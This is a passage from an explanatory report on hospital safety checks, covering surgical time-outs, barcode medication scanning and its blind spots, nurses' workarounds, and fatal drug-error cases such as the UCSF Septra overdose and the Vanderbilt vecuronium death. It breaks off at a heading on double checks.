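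Wrong-site surgery may be a thousand times rarer than the targets in Wolfe's rarest condition. If the effect carries over to time-outs, teams should be very bad at catching it, perhaps even worse than in the German study, where about 1 time-out in 15 contained an error. This is an inference, because looking for a weapon in a picture is a different task from hearing "left" and remembering that the chart says "right", and none of these experiments varied how often a time-out contained an error.

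### People are doing other things

Distraction during time-outs is well documented. In Copenhagen, a median of six people were present and five were paying attention. Muensterer and colleagues cite a study in which at least one person was actively distracted in more than a tenth of the procedures observed.

Part of the problem is when the check takes place. For *Improving the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist sign-out*, Tully, Ng and colleagues (2021) watched seven vascular operations in Oxford to study the sign-out, the checklist's last phase, at the end of an operation. They rated how busy each person was on a nine-point scale and treated anyone above 4 as too busy to take part fully. They rated four minutes around each of three events, or 28 minutes per event across the seven operations. Everyone was free for 3 of the 28 minutes around the instrument count, 2 around the patient's transfer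 to a trolley, and 10 around the final closure of the wound.

If a checklist requires everyone's attention at a moment when nobody can give it, the team will probably treat it as a formality. Distraction is a less certain explanation for incomplete time-outs. In Copenhagen, time-outs with higher engagement covered slightly more items, but this could easily have been chance. The link between engagement and completeness was clearer for the sign-out.

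### A tick counts and a catch does not

Hospitals usually monitor checklist use through records. An audit of the Oxford hospitals reported 90 to 100 percent compliance, but in their initial observations Tully and colleagues found a complete sign-out in only 71 of 110 operations. They suspect that tick-box audits persist because hospitals face disciplinary and financial consequences for missing their targets. A nurse can avoid trouble by ticking every box, but risks delaying everyone for no benefit by stopping an operation over a doubt.

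This is plausible, and there is some evidence that incentives affect what teams do. *Attitudes and compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist* reports on 860 observed operations at five Chinese hospitals. Compliance was about 80 percent overall but close to 100 percent at one hospital, where an inspection team went around the operating rooms and could impose sanctions. Only one hospital had such a team, so the inspections may not be the reason for its higher compliance. The inspections also rewarded going through the items, and the German teams did that perfectly but still missed nearly half of the errors.

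Rewarding people for catching errors might work better. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward weakens the rare-target effect in the laboratory. It is unknown whether reward would do the same for a surgical team, which might go years without a wrong-site error to catch.

Many surgeons also doubt the check's value. In a survey cited by Muensterer and colleagues, 94 percent of paediatric surgeons regularly used a checklist, but only 55 percent thought a time-out improved safety, and 63 percent would want the checklist used for an operation on their own child.

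### Everyone is responsible

When six people confirm the same fact, each may rely on the other five to have checked it. In Copenhagen, it was also unclear who should start the time-out. Nurses did so in 22 operations, gynaecologists in 21 and nurse anaesthetists in two.

Laboratory results suggest that adding people does not solve the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues had two people search together, they were no better at detecting rare targets. Each person may have relied on the other, but both could also have missed the same targets for other reasons.

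The better evidence comes from hospitals that clearly assigned responsibilities. Jain and colleagues assigned each checklist item to a specific team member and provided a memory aid. The share of items completed rose from 27 percent in 45 operations to 77 percent in 59 later ones. But the hospital also trained its staff and revised the checklist, so assigning responsibility may account for only part of the improvement.

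### Speaking up is costly

In the German study, anaesthesiologists made 64 percent of the catches, nurses 28 percent, surgical trainees 6 percent and medical students 1 percent. One would expect this if junior staff are afraid to contradict a senior surgeon, and Muensterer and colleagues think hierarchy played a part.

However, the anaesthesiologists' record may owe as much to their own information about the patient as to their status. They need the patient's age, weight and allergies to do their job, and they also have to speak during the time-out. A medical student may never have known the right answer. The study counted a catch only when someone spoke, so it cannot separate people who noticed nothing from people who noticed and kept quiet.

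Rennie and colleagues found that more experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out or complete it thoroughly. In the Chinese hospitals, teams covered fewer of the items that depended on the surgeon when a nurse led the time-out, perhaps because a nurse can read out a question but can't make the surgeon answer it.

### The error is already in the paperwork

Even an attentive team can miss an error that came from the booking or the clinic note, as with the patient who had signed a consent form for the wrong knee. Surgeons in the German study deliberately misstated the details of a correct consent form, so the 54 percent applies only to errors that the available records contradicted.

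In Copenhagen, the best opportunity to catch an error in the consent form was the check before anaesthesia, when every patient was awake and staff could compare the form with the patient's own account, the images and the mark on the skin. Staff confirmed the surgical site aloud during this check in 21 of 45 operations. They mentioned whether the images were on display in only one operation and never mentioned whether the site was marked, although the records showed the first item as complete in 31 operations and the second in 29. Gynaecologists took part in this check in only two of the 45 operations.

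### What has improved the checks, and for how long?

After their audit found 3.5 percent compliance, Brown and colleagues replaced the paper checklist with a reusable laminated one. They ran an education campaign for all the professions involved, coached staff in the operating room and adjusted the process based on staff feedback. Compliance rose to 63 percent over five rounds of observation, but more than a third of operations still fell short. The 63 percent figure comes from the project itself, so it does not show what happened once the coaching ended.

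Tully and colleagues moved the sign-out to when people were least busy, just after final wound closure and before anyone removed the drapes. The circulating nurse now had to address the surgeon directly, and the surgeon had to repeat the information back. A second part took place in the recovery room, where the surgeon, anaesthetist and scrub nurse agreed on a plan for the patient and wrote it down.

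Active participation rose from 21 of 34 operations to 31 of 34 in the vascular department, which had introduced a new sign-out. In an orthopaedic department that kept the standard sign-out, it fell from 53 of 76 to 19 of 41. Complete sign-outs became more common in both departments, but the increase was statistically significant only in the orthopaedic department. The departments were not assigned at random, and some observers dropped out before the new sign-out began. The researchers followed the new sign-out for about three months, too short a time to tell whether it would also become rote.

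Improvements to the time-out can last for at least several months, though few projects have checked. Muensterer and colleagues cite a test of an electronic whiteboard that guided teams through the time-out. Teams covered all the core items in about half of operations before the whiteboard, 80 percent one month after its introduction and 85 percent after nine months. In *Writing's on the wall*, Cushley, Knight and colleagues (2021) report 94 percent compliance with the time-out after they introduced a redesigned checklist at a British hospital trust, and 100 percent when they audited it again.

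Staff do not necessarily tire of checks when more are added. Timm-Holzer, Tschan and colleagues (2023), in *No signs of check-list fatigue*, observed 356 time-outs in three Swiss hospitals before and after surgeons began giving short briefings during operations. In these briefings, the surgeon pauses to explain progress, next steps and any problems, then invites questions. The time-outs became more complete, and observers rated them as less rushed and the teams as more engaged. The study had no control group, but the result is some evidence against the idea that every added check weakens the others. Feedback from colleagues may also help. Fridrich, Imhof and Staender (2022), in *A quality improvement initiative using peer audit and feedback to improve compliance*, found that compliance improved when staff watched each other's checks and commented immediately.

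These projects all measured whether teams covered the items, took part or paid attention, but none measured whether teams caught more errors. The German teams showed that how well a team does on those measures and how well it catches errors can differ widely.

The laboratory work suggests one way to help teams catch errors. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly. The only one that worked was adding short periods in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right, though this also led to more false alarms. The surgical equivalent would be to plant errors regularly and tell the team each time whether they caught them. Muensterer and colleagues came close to doing this, but they reported a single detection rate for the whole 16 months, so we don't know whether their teams improved with practice.

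## Which drug errors does barcode scanning catch, and which does it let through?

Barcode scanning catches many of the errors nurses make when carrying out an order, such as picking up the wrong drug or going to the wrong patient. It lets through almost every error in the order itself, because the software checks the dose against the order. In 2013 a hospital in San Francisco gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one, after a scan confirmed that the dose matched the order.

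Scanning avoids some weaknesses of the time-out. Software compares codes the same way every time, however rare errors are, and nobody has to contradict a senior surgeon to set off a warning.

### One dose, step by step

Suppose a doctor orders one 40 mg tablet for a patient at 8 a.m. When the doctor enters the order, the hospital's computer system may warn that the dose is unusually high or that the patient has an allergy. A pharmacist then compares the order with the usual dose and the patient's details. Both steps can reveal that the doctor chose the wrong dose. They matter because staff make most drug errors while prescribing, according to *The Role of Bar Coding and Smart Pumps in Safety* (Rothschild and Keohane, 2008).

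Next, the pharmacy prepares the tablet in its own barcoded package, and staff scan the package before it leaves to confirm that it contains what the doctor ordered. At one hospital that Rothschild and Keohane cite, pharmacists missed dispensing errors in 0.75 percent of doses.

At the bedside, the nurse scans the package again. The barcode identifies the drug and its strength, and the software compares them with the order. The nurse then scans the patient's wristband, and the software checks that the order is for that patient. It can also compare the time with the schedule. If something does not match, the software alerts the nurse. Finally, the nurse scans her badge, and the software records the dose in the patient's chart.

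The software can reject a correct dose because it matches barcodes very literally. If a patient is due 40 mg and the pharmacy sends two 20 mg tablets, the nurse may get a warning because the software accepts only the barcode of a 40 mg tablet (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008, *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*).

The final record can also be unreliable. Koppel and colleagues describe systems that prompt the nurse to document the dose right after the scan, when she may still have to crush the tablet or wait for the patient to swallow it. If she documents it then, the chart shows that she scanned the tablet, but the patient may never have taken it.

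### Does scanning reduce errors?

Drug errors are far more common than wrong-site surgery, so researchers can measure whether a check reduces them. Staff in English hospitals make an estimated 37 million errors a year when giving drugs, 2.8 million of them moderate or severe, according to *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025).

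Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, studied a US academic hospital as it introduced scanning together with an electronic record of each dose. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses on units with and without the system. Leaving aside doses given early or late, they found errors in 11.5 percent of doses without the system and 6.8 percent with it. Errors that two clinicians judged potentially harmful fell from 3.1 to 1.6 percent of doses.

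The starting error rate was not unusual. Rothschild and Keohane cite an earlier study of 24 hospitals that found errors in 11 percent of doses, again excluding timing errors.

But the study tested scanning together with an electronic medication record. Researchers also reviewed 3,082 order transcriptions and found mistakes in 6.1 percent of them on units without the new system and none on units with it. The electronic record is probably the reason, since it takes orders directly from the ordering system and nobody has to copy them. It may also explain some of the improvement at the bedside, because a nurse working from an accurate list will make fewer mistakes even if she never scans anything.

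The study also had no randomised control group, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed. The halving was in errors that clinicians judged could cause harm, not in measured injuries. Still, the drop is large, and observers measured it by watching nurses at work, whereas most figures on wrong-site surgery depend on staff reporting their own mistakes.

Even with scanning, about 1 dose in 15 involved an error. Doses given at the wrong time fell by 27 percent, but potentially harmful timing errors did not fall significantly. The software can alert a nurse to a late dose, but it can't undo the delay, and she may have several other patients waiting.

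### Has the effect held up?

An early review, *Bar code technology and medication administration error* (Young, Slebodnik and Sands, 2010), concluded that scanning did not unequivocally reduce errors, though it did reveal some that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. *Bar code medication administration technology* (Miller, Fortier and Garrison, 2011) found that the system at one academic medical center flagged potential errors, particularly with high-alert drugs, which are the most likely to cause serious harm when used in error.

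Mahmoud and colleagues summarise four systematic reviews, which suggest that barcode scanning may reduce errors in the drug, dose, patient and route but does little to prevent timing errors. This fits what Poon and colleagues found. Results vary considerably between studies. Mahmoud and colleagues think this may depend on how hospitals set up the system and how nurses use it, since nurses sometimes bypass the scan.

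Newer studies have not settled how large the effect is. Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*, tested scanning together with a new way of packaging drugs in an uncontrolled before-and-after study in the Netherlands. A British team, Tolley, Watson and colleagues (2022), ran a before-and-after feasibility study, *The impact of a novel medication scanner on administration errors*. Eze, Marufu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, pooled studies of many measures against drug errors, found that the effects varied, and suggested that hospitals combine several of them.

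Most of the evidence also comes from the United States, where hospitals usually supply drugs in single-dose packages. British nurses are more likely to take tablets from a full box in the ward's medicine room, or to use medicine the patient brought from home, which may carry a different barcode from the hospital's stock. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore planned to watch 3,600 doses at three UK hospital trusts and work out which alerts pointed to a real error.

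Scanning could plausibly bring some benefit in Britain too. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* cites a UK study in which scanning greatly increased the share of patients whose identity nurses checked. The paper does not report whether the extra checks prevented errors. But a nurse who scans the wristband has to be with the right patient to get a match, and before scanning was introduced she might not have checked at all.

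All of this evidence is about how well nurses carry out orders. Researchers often count only departures from the order as errors, so scanning could look just as effective in a hospital whose doctors often ordered the wrong dose.

### How a scan confirmed 38½ tablets

The overdose happened at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where Robert Wachter was chief of hospital medicine. He interviewed the staff involved and made the case the core of his book *The Digital Doctor*. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he says the hospital had "the best computer system that money can buy".

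The boy had a rare genetic disease that caused repeated infections, and he had come in for a colonoscopy. At home he took one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day. After the doctor ordered it in hospital, a pharmacist told her to change the entry so that the dose would be 160 mg, which is one tablet. She typed 160, but the unit on the order was milligrams per kilogram, according to Salber (2015), in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*. A dose of 160 mg per kilogram is one tablet for every kilogram of body weight. The boy must have weighed about 38.5 kg, because the order came to:

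160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg = 38½ tablets of 160 mg

Accounts differ on where the unit came from. Salber writes that the system kept it from the previous order. EyeWorld, a magazine for eye surgeons, reports that milligrams per kilogram was the default for children under 40 kg, which is consistent with this patient's weight. In both accounts, the doctor typed the right number, but the unit made the dose wrong.

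In a 2015 Lean Blog interview, *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare*, Wachter goes through the five or six opportunities to catch the error after that.

The ordering software alerted the doctor. She had dozens of other tasks and assumed it was one more pointless warning, EyeWorld reports. The order then went to the pharmacist, who also ignored an alert. He was sharing a space the size of a camper van with three other pharmacists, and alerts came up for most of the drugs he handled. A pharmacist had just asked for 160 mg, so an order containing the number 160 may also have looked like the expected correction. Wachter's interviewer, who had read the book, recalled that the pharmacist also knew the doctor was good and supposed that the dose might belong to a research protocol.

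In the past, a pharmacy technician would have counted out the tablets by hand, and Wachter thinks that person would have stopped about halfway and asked what was going on. But the hospital had bought a $7 million robot, which packed all 38½ tablets. A hospital pharmacist told Wachter that because the robot was so expensive and so accurate, "they eliminated the step of the pharmacist checking on the robot." The technology writer Nicholas Carr, who quotes the remark on his blog, Rough Type, argues that the sealed, barcoded packages made the dose look official.

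The nurse had doubts. She had worked at the hospital for ten months and was filling in on an unfamiliar floor. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. She knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved the order, and she expected the barcode scan to resolve her doubts. When she scanned the first tablet, the software indicated that she needed 38 more.

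The patient did not object either. His mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, so he swallowed them all. Staff discovered the error only after he complained of anxiety, confusion and tingling so strong that he felt "numb all over" (*Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare*, The Hospitalist, 2016). He had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived after spending about an extra week in intensive care.

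*The downsides of automating health care* (2015), by a surgeon who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel, lists several things the hospital's own investigation blamed, including an overcomplicated ordering program, a busy pharmacy, too many alerts and a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer.

### A check is no better than its reference record

Wachter says he had not realised until he analysed this case that "the barcode's job is to defend the order". The scanner correctly confirmed that the tablets matched the order, and the robot also did exactly what the order required. If the reference record is wrong, a more accurate check will enforce the error more reliably.

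The scan should not have reassured the nurse, and Bayes' rule explains why. It gives the odds that the order was wrong, once she has seen the match:

odds after the scan = odds before the scan × P(match if the order is wrong) / P(match if the order is right)

When a nurse scans the tablets the order calls for, the software is almost certain to report a match, whether or not the doctor chose the right dose. The match therefore shouldn't change the odds that the dose is wrong. If the nurse thought there was an even chance of a mistake before the scan, she should have thought the same afterwards, but the match helped to settle her doubts. Wachter told GBH that people defer to technology "because we've gotten so used to it being righter than we are".

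The other barriers seem to have failed partly because each person relied on someone else's check, so the order passed through five or six apparent checks with little independent review. The nurse trusted the order because a doctor and a pharmacist had approved it. The pharmacist apparently trusted the doctor. The hospital didn't check the robot's work because the robot filled orders accurately, but it couldn't detect an order that made no sense.

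The alerts were the exception, because ordering software can recognise an overdose only if it has information besides the order, such as the drug's normal range. The software detected a problem twice before the robot packed any tablets, but both alerts were soft stops, and both people dismissed them. A hard stop might have prevented the overdose. Rothschild and Keohane describe how hard stops can work in infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein. A pump can let a nurse confirm an unusually high insulin rate of 20 units an hour but block a rate of 200.

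This is one extreme case, reconstructed from interviews, and it doesn't show how often scanning confirms a wrong order. It may also make human judgement look more reliable than it is, because a technician would probably have noticed 38½ tablets but might well have missed two tablets instead of one. Wachter himself is sure that computers have made care safer overall.

### The same mistake on either side of the order

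In a case on PSNet, unlike the one in San Francisco, the doctor's order was correct. It was for 800 mg of phenytoin, an anti-seizure drug, which would have taken four vials. The nurse misread the order as 8,000 mg, collected 32 vials from three dispensing machines and gave the whole amount. The patient died within minutes.

Both nurses handled an obviously excessive amount of a drug. If the second nurse had scanned each vial against the order, the software could have warned her at the fifth vial. But because the software compares vials with the order, it would have accepted all 32 if the doctor had ordered 8,000 mg by mistake.

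The order can also be wrong because the doctor misread something. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) describes a near miss in which a doctor mistook "U-100", an insulin concentration, for a dose of 100 units. The pharmacy's software had no dose limits for insulin, so it did not flag the order, and a barcode scan would not have flagged it either.

Other errors happen after the scan. Rothschild and Keohane cite a British study that found errors in 42 percent of intravenous doses, and injecting the drug too fast was especially common. Scanning the barcode identifies the drug in the syringe, but it can't catch this error because the nurse scans before starting the injection.

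A correct order can also become wrong when the patient's condition changes. Suppose a patient is due a tablet for high blood pressure, but their blood pressure has dropped dangerously overnight. The tablet still matches the order. The doctor may have added an instruction to withhold it below a certain pressure, but that only helps if the nurse sees it. Koppel and colleagues describe a system that could not fit all such information on one screen. Nurses had to click an icon to read the rest, and the icon did not show whether there was anything to read.

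The table assumes that nurses scan every package and the wristband on the patient's own wrist.

| Error | Example | Can scanning detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | The nurse takes the tablet to the next bed | Yes, the wristband does not match the order |
| Wrong drug or strength | The nurse picks up a vial of concentrated heparin, a blood thinner, instead of a dilute one | Yes, the package does not match the order |
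| Wrong amount, correct order | 32 vials of phenytoin instead of four | Yes, if the software counts the vials |
| Wrong dose in the order | 38½ tablets of Septra instead of one | No, the scan confirms the wrong dose |
| Missed dose | Nobody gives the 8 a.m. tablet | Not by the scan itself, but the software can flag an overdue dose |
| Wrong technique | The nurse injects the right drug too fast | No, the error happens after the scan |
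| Changed condition | The patient's blood pressure has dropped since the doctor ordered the tablet | No, unless someone updates the order first |

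## Why do nurses work around the scanner, and what follows?

Nurses work around the scanner mostly because scanning is slow or impossible when a patient is due a drug. The wristband may be missing, the barcode may not read, or the computer cart may not fit through the door. Some workarounds skip the check openly and leave a trace in the records. Others imitate the check, so the records show a normal scan even though nothing was checked. Errors are more common in doses that involve a workaround, but nobody has shown that workarounds cause most of those errors.

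### Fifteen types of workaround

Koppel and colleagues studied scanning at five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They combined five methods, because each alone would have revealed only some of the workarounds. They watched and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings about the scanners, and helped one hospital list everything that could go wrong with a dose. They also analysed a month of override records from four of the hospitals. Nurses override the scanner when they document a dose without a confirming scan, and the software then prompts them for a reason.

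They found 15 types of workaround, which they sorted into three groups:

- Seven types leave out a step. For example, a second nurse confirms a high-risk drug without looking at it.
- In one type, the nurse does things in the wrong order and documents a dose before the patient has taken it.
- Seven types change a step or add one that the hospital has not authorised, such as scanning a barcode after removing it from the drug.

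Koppel and colleagues also listed 31 causes of workarounds, including dead batteries, lost wireless connections, wristbands that patients had chewed, and scanners that beeped for both good and bad scans. Some barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan. Most causes can lead to several workarounds. They linked slow or difficult scanning procedures to 14 of the 15 types of workaround.

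Nurses overrode the scanner for 10.3 percent of the drugs they charted and 4.2 percent of the patients. Over a later 12-month period, warnings apparently led them to change the drug or the patient about 4 times in every 1,000. A nurse at these hospitals would therefore have overridden the scanner far more often than she saw it catch a mistake.

### How a scan can succeed without checking anything

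Nurses made copies of patients' wristband barcodes and stuck them on doorjambs, on clipboards, in supply rooms and on the scanner itself. Some wore several on their sleeves. Suppose two patients share a room, and the barcode on the doorjamb belongs to the one by the window. When the nurse scans it along with that patient's tablet, the software records that the right patient received the right drug. But the scan has established only that a doctor ordered the tablet for the patient by the window. The record would be the same if the nurse then gave the tablet to the other patient.

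Another shortcut is to scan one packet several times. If a patient is due four 50 mg tablets, the nurse may scan the first packet four times instead of scanning each one. The software counts 200 mg and accepts the dose. But if one of the other packets holds a similar-looking 100 mg tablet, the patient gets 250 mg. Scanning every packet would reveal the mistake.

In both cases, the software receives false information. But a workaround can also defeat the check when the information is correct. Some carts were too big for the patients' rooms or had to stay plugged in, so nurses left them in the hallway and took only the scanner to the bedside. If a nurse scans the wrong patient's wristband, the software detects the mismatch and displays a warning on the cart. She can't see it from the room, so she gives the drug. Some nurses also muted the alarm to avoid disturbing patients.

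### Do workarounds cause errors?

Koppel and colleagues did not measure errors, but a Dutch team later did. In *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) report on 5,793 doses that observers watched nurses give to 1,230 hospital patients. After statistical adjustment, the odds of an error were 3.06 times as high when the nurse used a workaround (confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). The increase in the error rate itself is smaller than the increase in the odds. For example, if 10 percent of doses without a workaround involved an error, about 25 percent of doses with one would.

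Most doses in these hospitals involved a workaround. The abstract reports 66 percent, but *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), which uses the same data, reports 3,633 doses with a workaround, or 62.7 percent. The lower figure is easier to trust because it comes with a count.

The link between workarounds and errors could have several explanations. Having too many patients may cause a nurse both to skip scans and to forget doses. A drug that never arrived from the pharmacy could lead to both a workaround and a missed dose. The researchers adjusted for some differences between doses, but could not do so for factors they did not record.

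Of the errors observed, 78 percent were omissions, in which the patient did not get a drug that was due. Only 8 percent involved a drug nobody had ordered, and 6 percent a wrong dose. Scanning a copied wristband can easily lead a nurse to give a drug to the wrong patient, but it is hard to see how it would make her forget one. A nurse also doesn't scan a drug she doesn't give, so the observers might have counted the same missed dose as both a workaround and an error, depending on how they classified such cases.

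The observers had instructions to step in if they saw a potentially dangerous error, and they never had to. So the study is good evidence that workarounds and errors occur together, but weak evidence about how often a workaround seriously harms someone.

### Busy wards and evening rounds

In the 2020 paper, nurses used workarounds for 85 percent of doses on wards with six or more patients per nurse, compared with 45 percent on wards with five or fewer. They did so for 94 percent of doses in the evening round, from 6 to 10 p.m., compared with 54 percent in the morning. Both differences remained after adjustment, with odds ratios of 5.61 for the higher patient load and 3.60 for the evening round.

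This is consistent with nurses skipping scans when they are short of time. But the four hospitals averaged four, five, six and seven patients per nurse, and each used different scanning software, so some of the apparent effect of staffing may come from differences between the hospitals or their software. The results for days of the week are harder to interpret, because workarounds were significantly more likely on Mondays than on Sundays in the statistical model, but the raw percentages were almost the same.

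Nurses with more than two years of experience were no less likely to use workarounds than those with less. This suggests that beginners' mistakes are not the main problem, although the researchers used only that one cutoff to compare experience.

Time of day also seems to matter in Britain. Man, Blandford and colleagues (2025) followed five wards through their first 16 months of scanning and found that scanning rates varied with the time of day, the type of ward and the form of the drug.

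### What override records miss

Hospitals can easily count overrides because the software logs each one, and the reasons nurses enter can point to problems worth fixing. In the month Koppel and colleagues analysed, a missing or unreadable wristband accounted for 3,631 of about 6,000 patient overrides. Dead batteries and other equipment problems accounted for another 1,334.

The reasons nurses gave for drug overrides were less useful because, in about three-quarters of cases, they reported that the barcode would not scan but did not say why. An override can also be appropriate, for example when the software rejects a correct dose because the pharmacy sent tablets of a different strength.

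The bigger problem is that when a nurse scans a copied wristband, the software logs a normal scan, not an override. A ward where nurses do this routinely could have better figures than one where they report every missing wristband. Timestamps might expose some of these scans, since nobody can scan the wrists of three patients in different rooms within a few seconds. But Koppel and colleagues warn that their override data do not measure how often workarounds happen, and they found many workarounds only by watching or talking to nurses.

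Hospitals that set targets for scanning could push nurses from visible workarounds to hidden ones. A nurse who openly overrides the scanner lowers her ward's scanning rate, but one who scans a barcode on her belt raises it. This is an inference, as none of these studies tested the effect of targets.

### How an override led to a death

Nurses can also override the electronic cabinets that store drugs on hospital wards. A cabinet normally gives a nurse the drugs on her patient's list of orders, but in an emergency she can override it to take a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. In December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville used an override when there was no emergency, and her patient died.

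The main official account is *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that inspected the hospital. The patient had come in with bleeding in the brain, but she was awake and alert. On 26 December, she was waiting for a scan in the radiology department when she asked for something for her claustrophobia. A doctor ordered Versed, a sedative. The order was in the system at 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist verified it two minutes later.

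The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, looked for Versed on the patient's list but didn't find it, because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She used the override, typed "VE", and at 2:59 took out the first drug that came up, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. She was talking to a trainee about another task as she typed, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*.

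Vaught had several chances to notice the mistake. A red box on the screen stated that overrides were for urgent orders, and the cap of the vial read "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". Vecuronium is a powder that must be mixed with liquid, whereas Versed comes as a liquid. Vaught read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but not the name on the front, and then wrote "Versed" on the bag she put it in, according to PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*.

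Scanning the vial would probably have stopped Vaught, because the patient had no order for vecuronium. She looked for a scanner in radiology, according to a summary of the case by the University of Florida (2022), but the hospital had not yet introduced scanning there. She gave the injection and left. At 3:29 staff called an emergency team, and the patient died the next day.

The override let Vaught take a drug nobody had ordered, and radiology had no scanner to catch it later. The override was also unnecessary, because the cabinet already had the approved order for the right drug under another name.

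### Were overrides routine at Vanderbilt?

Prosecutors called the override reckless. Vaught told the state nursing board, "Overriding was something we did as part of our practice every day", according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* (2022). She said that an upgrade to the hospital's record system was causing delays at the cabinets and that the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to get around the delays. A former colleague called by the prosecution also testified that all the hospital's nurses had delays in late 2017 and could use overrides to avoid them. Vaught said that caring for this one patient had taken at least 20 overrides in three days, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurse's criminal case shows risks of regular health tech overrides*.

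However, the hospital's medication safety officer testified that the technical problems had ended weeks before the death. The hospital has neither confirmed nor denied that overrides were widespread. ECRI's *Avoiding the Blame Game in Preventing Medical Errors* points out that the federal report does not discuss how many overrides nurses made each day, so the report does not settle the matter.

Vaught's account, if right, explains how the exception became routine. Nurses needed the override even for a bag of fluids, so they would have seen the warning about urgent orders many times when nothing was wrong. The habit could also have outlasted the delays. A nurse who has learned that ordered drugs often fail to appear will probably use the override the next time one is missing, even if she simply searched for the wrong name.

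In 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of negligent homicide and neglect of an impaired adult, and she received three years of probation. A state investigator testified that the health department thought the hospital had a "heavy burden of responsibility", but the state did not penalise it.

The hospital removed vecuronium from the override list in March 2018. It kept a similar drug, rocuronium, on the list because it judged delays in an emergency more dangerous than the risk of another mix-up. Staff must now type "PARA", for "paralyzing agent", to find either drug. The two largest makers of drug cabinets have also changed their machines so that nurses must type more than two letters, according to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted in Patient's Death Turns Fatal Drug Error Into a Cautionary Tale* (2026). Many hospitals now require a wristband scan anywhere a patient receives a drug.

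### Breaking the rules or repairing a bad design?

Some people see workarounds as violations for which hospitals should hold nurses responsible. Others see them as nurses' way of getting drugs to patients despite a badly designed system. ISMP took the second view of the Vanderbilt case and called for changes to the system instead of a prosecution.

There is plenty of evidence that bad design leads to workarounds. In the Dutch hospitals, 28 percent of the workarounds involved problems with scanning the patient, such as a missing wristband, which even a disciplined nurse cannot scan. On two wards of a Norwegian hospital, observers found that nurses did not scan 29 percent of drugs. But they scanned 91 percent of the drugs that had a usable barcode, so roughly three-quarters of the unscanned drugs could not have been scanned.

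Other studies describe similar obstacles. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, which followed staff on children's wards, reports unreliable wristband printers, shared laptops that were often in use elsewhere, and liquid medicines that dripped onto their own barcodes. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of qualitative studies, found that materials, system design and the work environment came up only as obstacles to scanning. But such studies rely heavily on what staff say, and staff may prefer to blame the equipment.

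Following the rule can also create a danger. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) spent 91 shifts on six wards in two Australian hospitals for *"I know I shouldn't but …" the inevitable tension of using workarounds*. They studied electronic drug records in general, not just scanners. One nurse left the computer cart at the door of an infectious patient's room, saying she had to weigh the risk of spreading resistant bacteria against the risk of a drug error. Others in the same position still tried to check the drug, but less reliably, by writing the patient's details on the medicine cup or having a colleague read the order aloud from the doorway.

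The best evidence that design only partly explains workarounds comes from comparing wards. *Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff* found that nurses reported the same obstacles whether their wards scanned often or rarely. If so, the obstacles alone can't explain the difference in scanning rates, and AHRQ PSNet concludes that team culture and accountability play a crucial role. Debono and colleagues also found that some wards did not accept workarounds, and that nurses who moved between wards tended to adopt each ward's norms.

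But culture can encourage workarounds too. At one of the Australian hospitals, the software showed an alert for overdue drugs next to the patient's name, where colleagues could see it, and nurses felt it marked them as lazy or unable to cope. At the other hospital, the alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart, and nurses generally saw it as a helpful reminder. Some nurses cleared an alert by marking the drug as "delayed", which did not get the drug to the patient any sooner.

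Both views are partly right, and which one fits depends on the workaround. A nurse who overrides the scanner because a wristband is missing has little choice, and the hospital can learn from her override what to fix. A nurse who keeps copied barcodes on her belt has disabled the check for every patient she treats, even if she started because the cart was too big to fit through the door. Hospitals have good reason to stop her, but confiscating the barcodes won't fix the problem with the cart. Koppel and colleagues recommend making the policy easier to follow than to work around, and coaching staff instead of punishing them. Punishment could also make workarounds harder to find. The Australian nurses often lowered their voices when they discussed workarounds, and some feared that managers who tolerated the practice would abandon them if something went wrong.

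## What separates a check that catches errors from one that is only performed?

A check is more likely to catch an error if the checker doesn't already know what answer to expect, has to produce the answer instead of just confirming it, and can stop the act when something doesn't match. Researchers have tested these properties mostly one at a time, and mostly in ordering and giving drugs. Randomised trials support requiring people to type in an answer and blocking suspect orders, though one trial of blocking ended early because it delayed treatment. There is weaker evidence for keeping the checker from knowing the expected answer, although experts often call this independence the key to a good double check.

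### Two nurses and one answer

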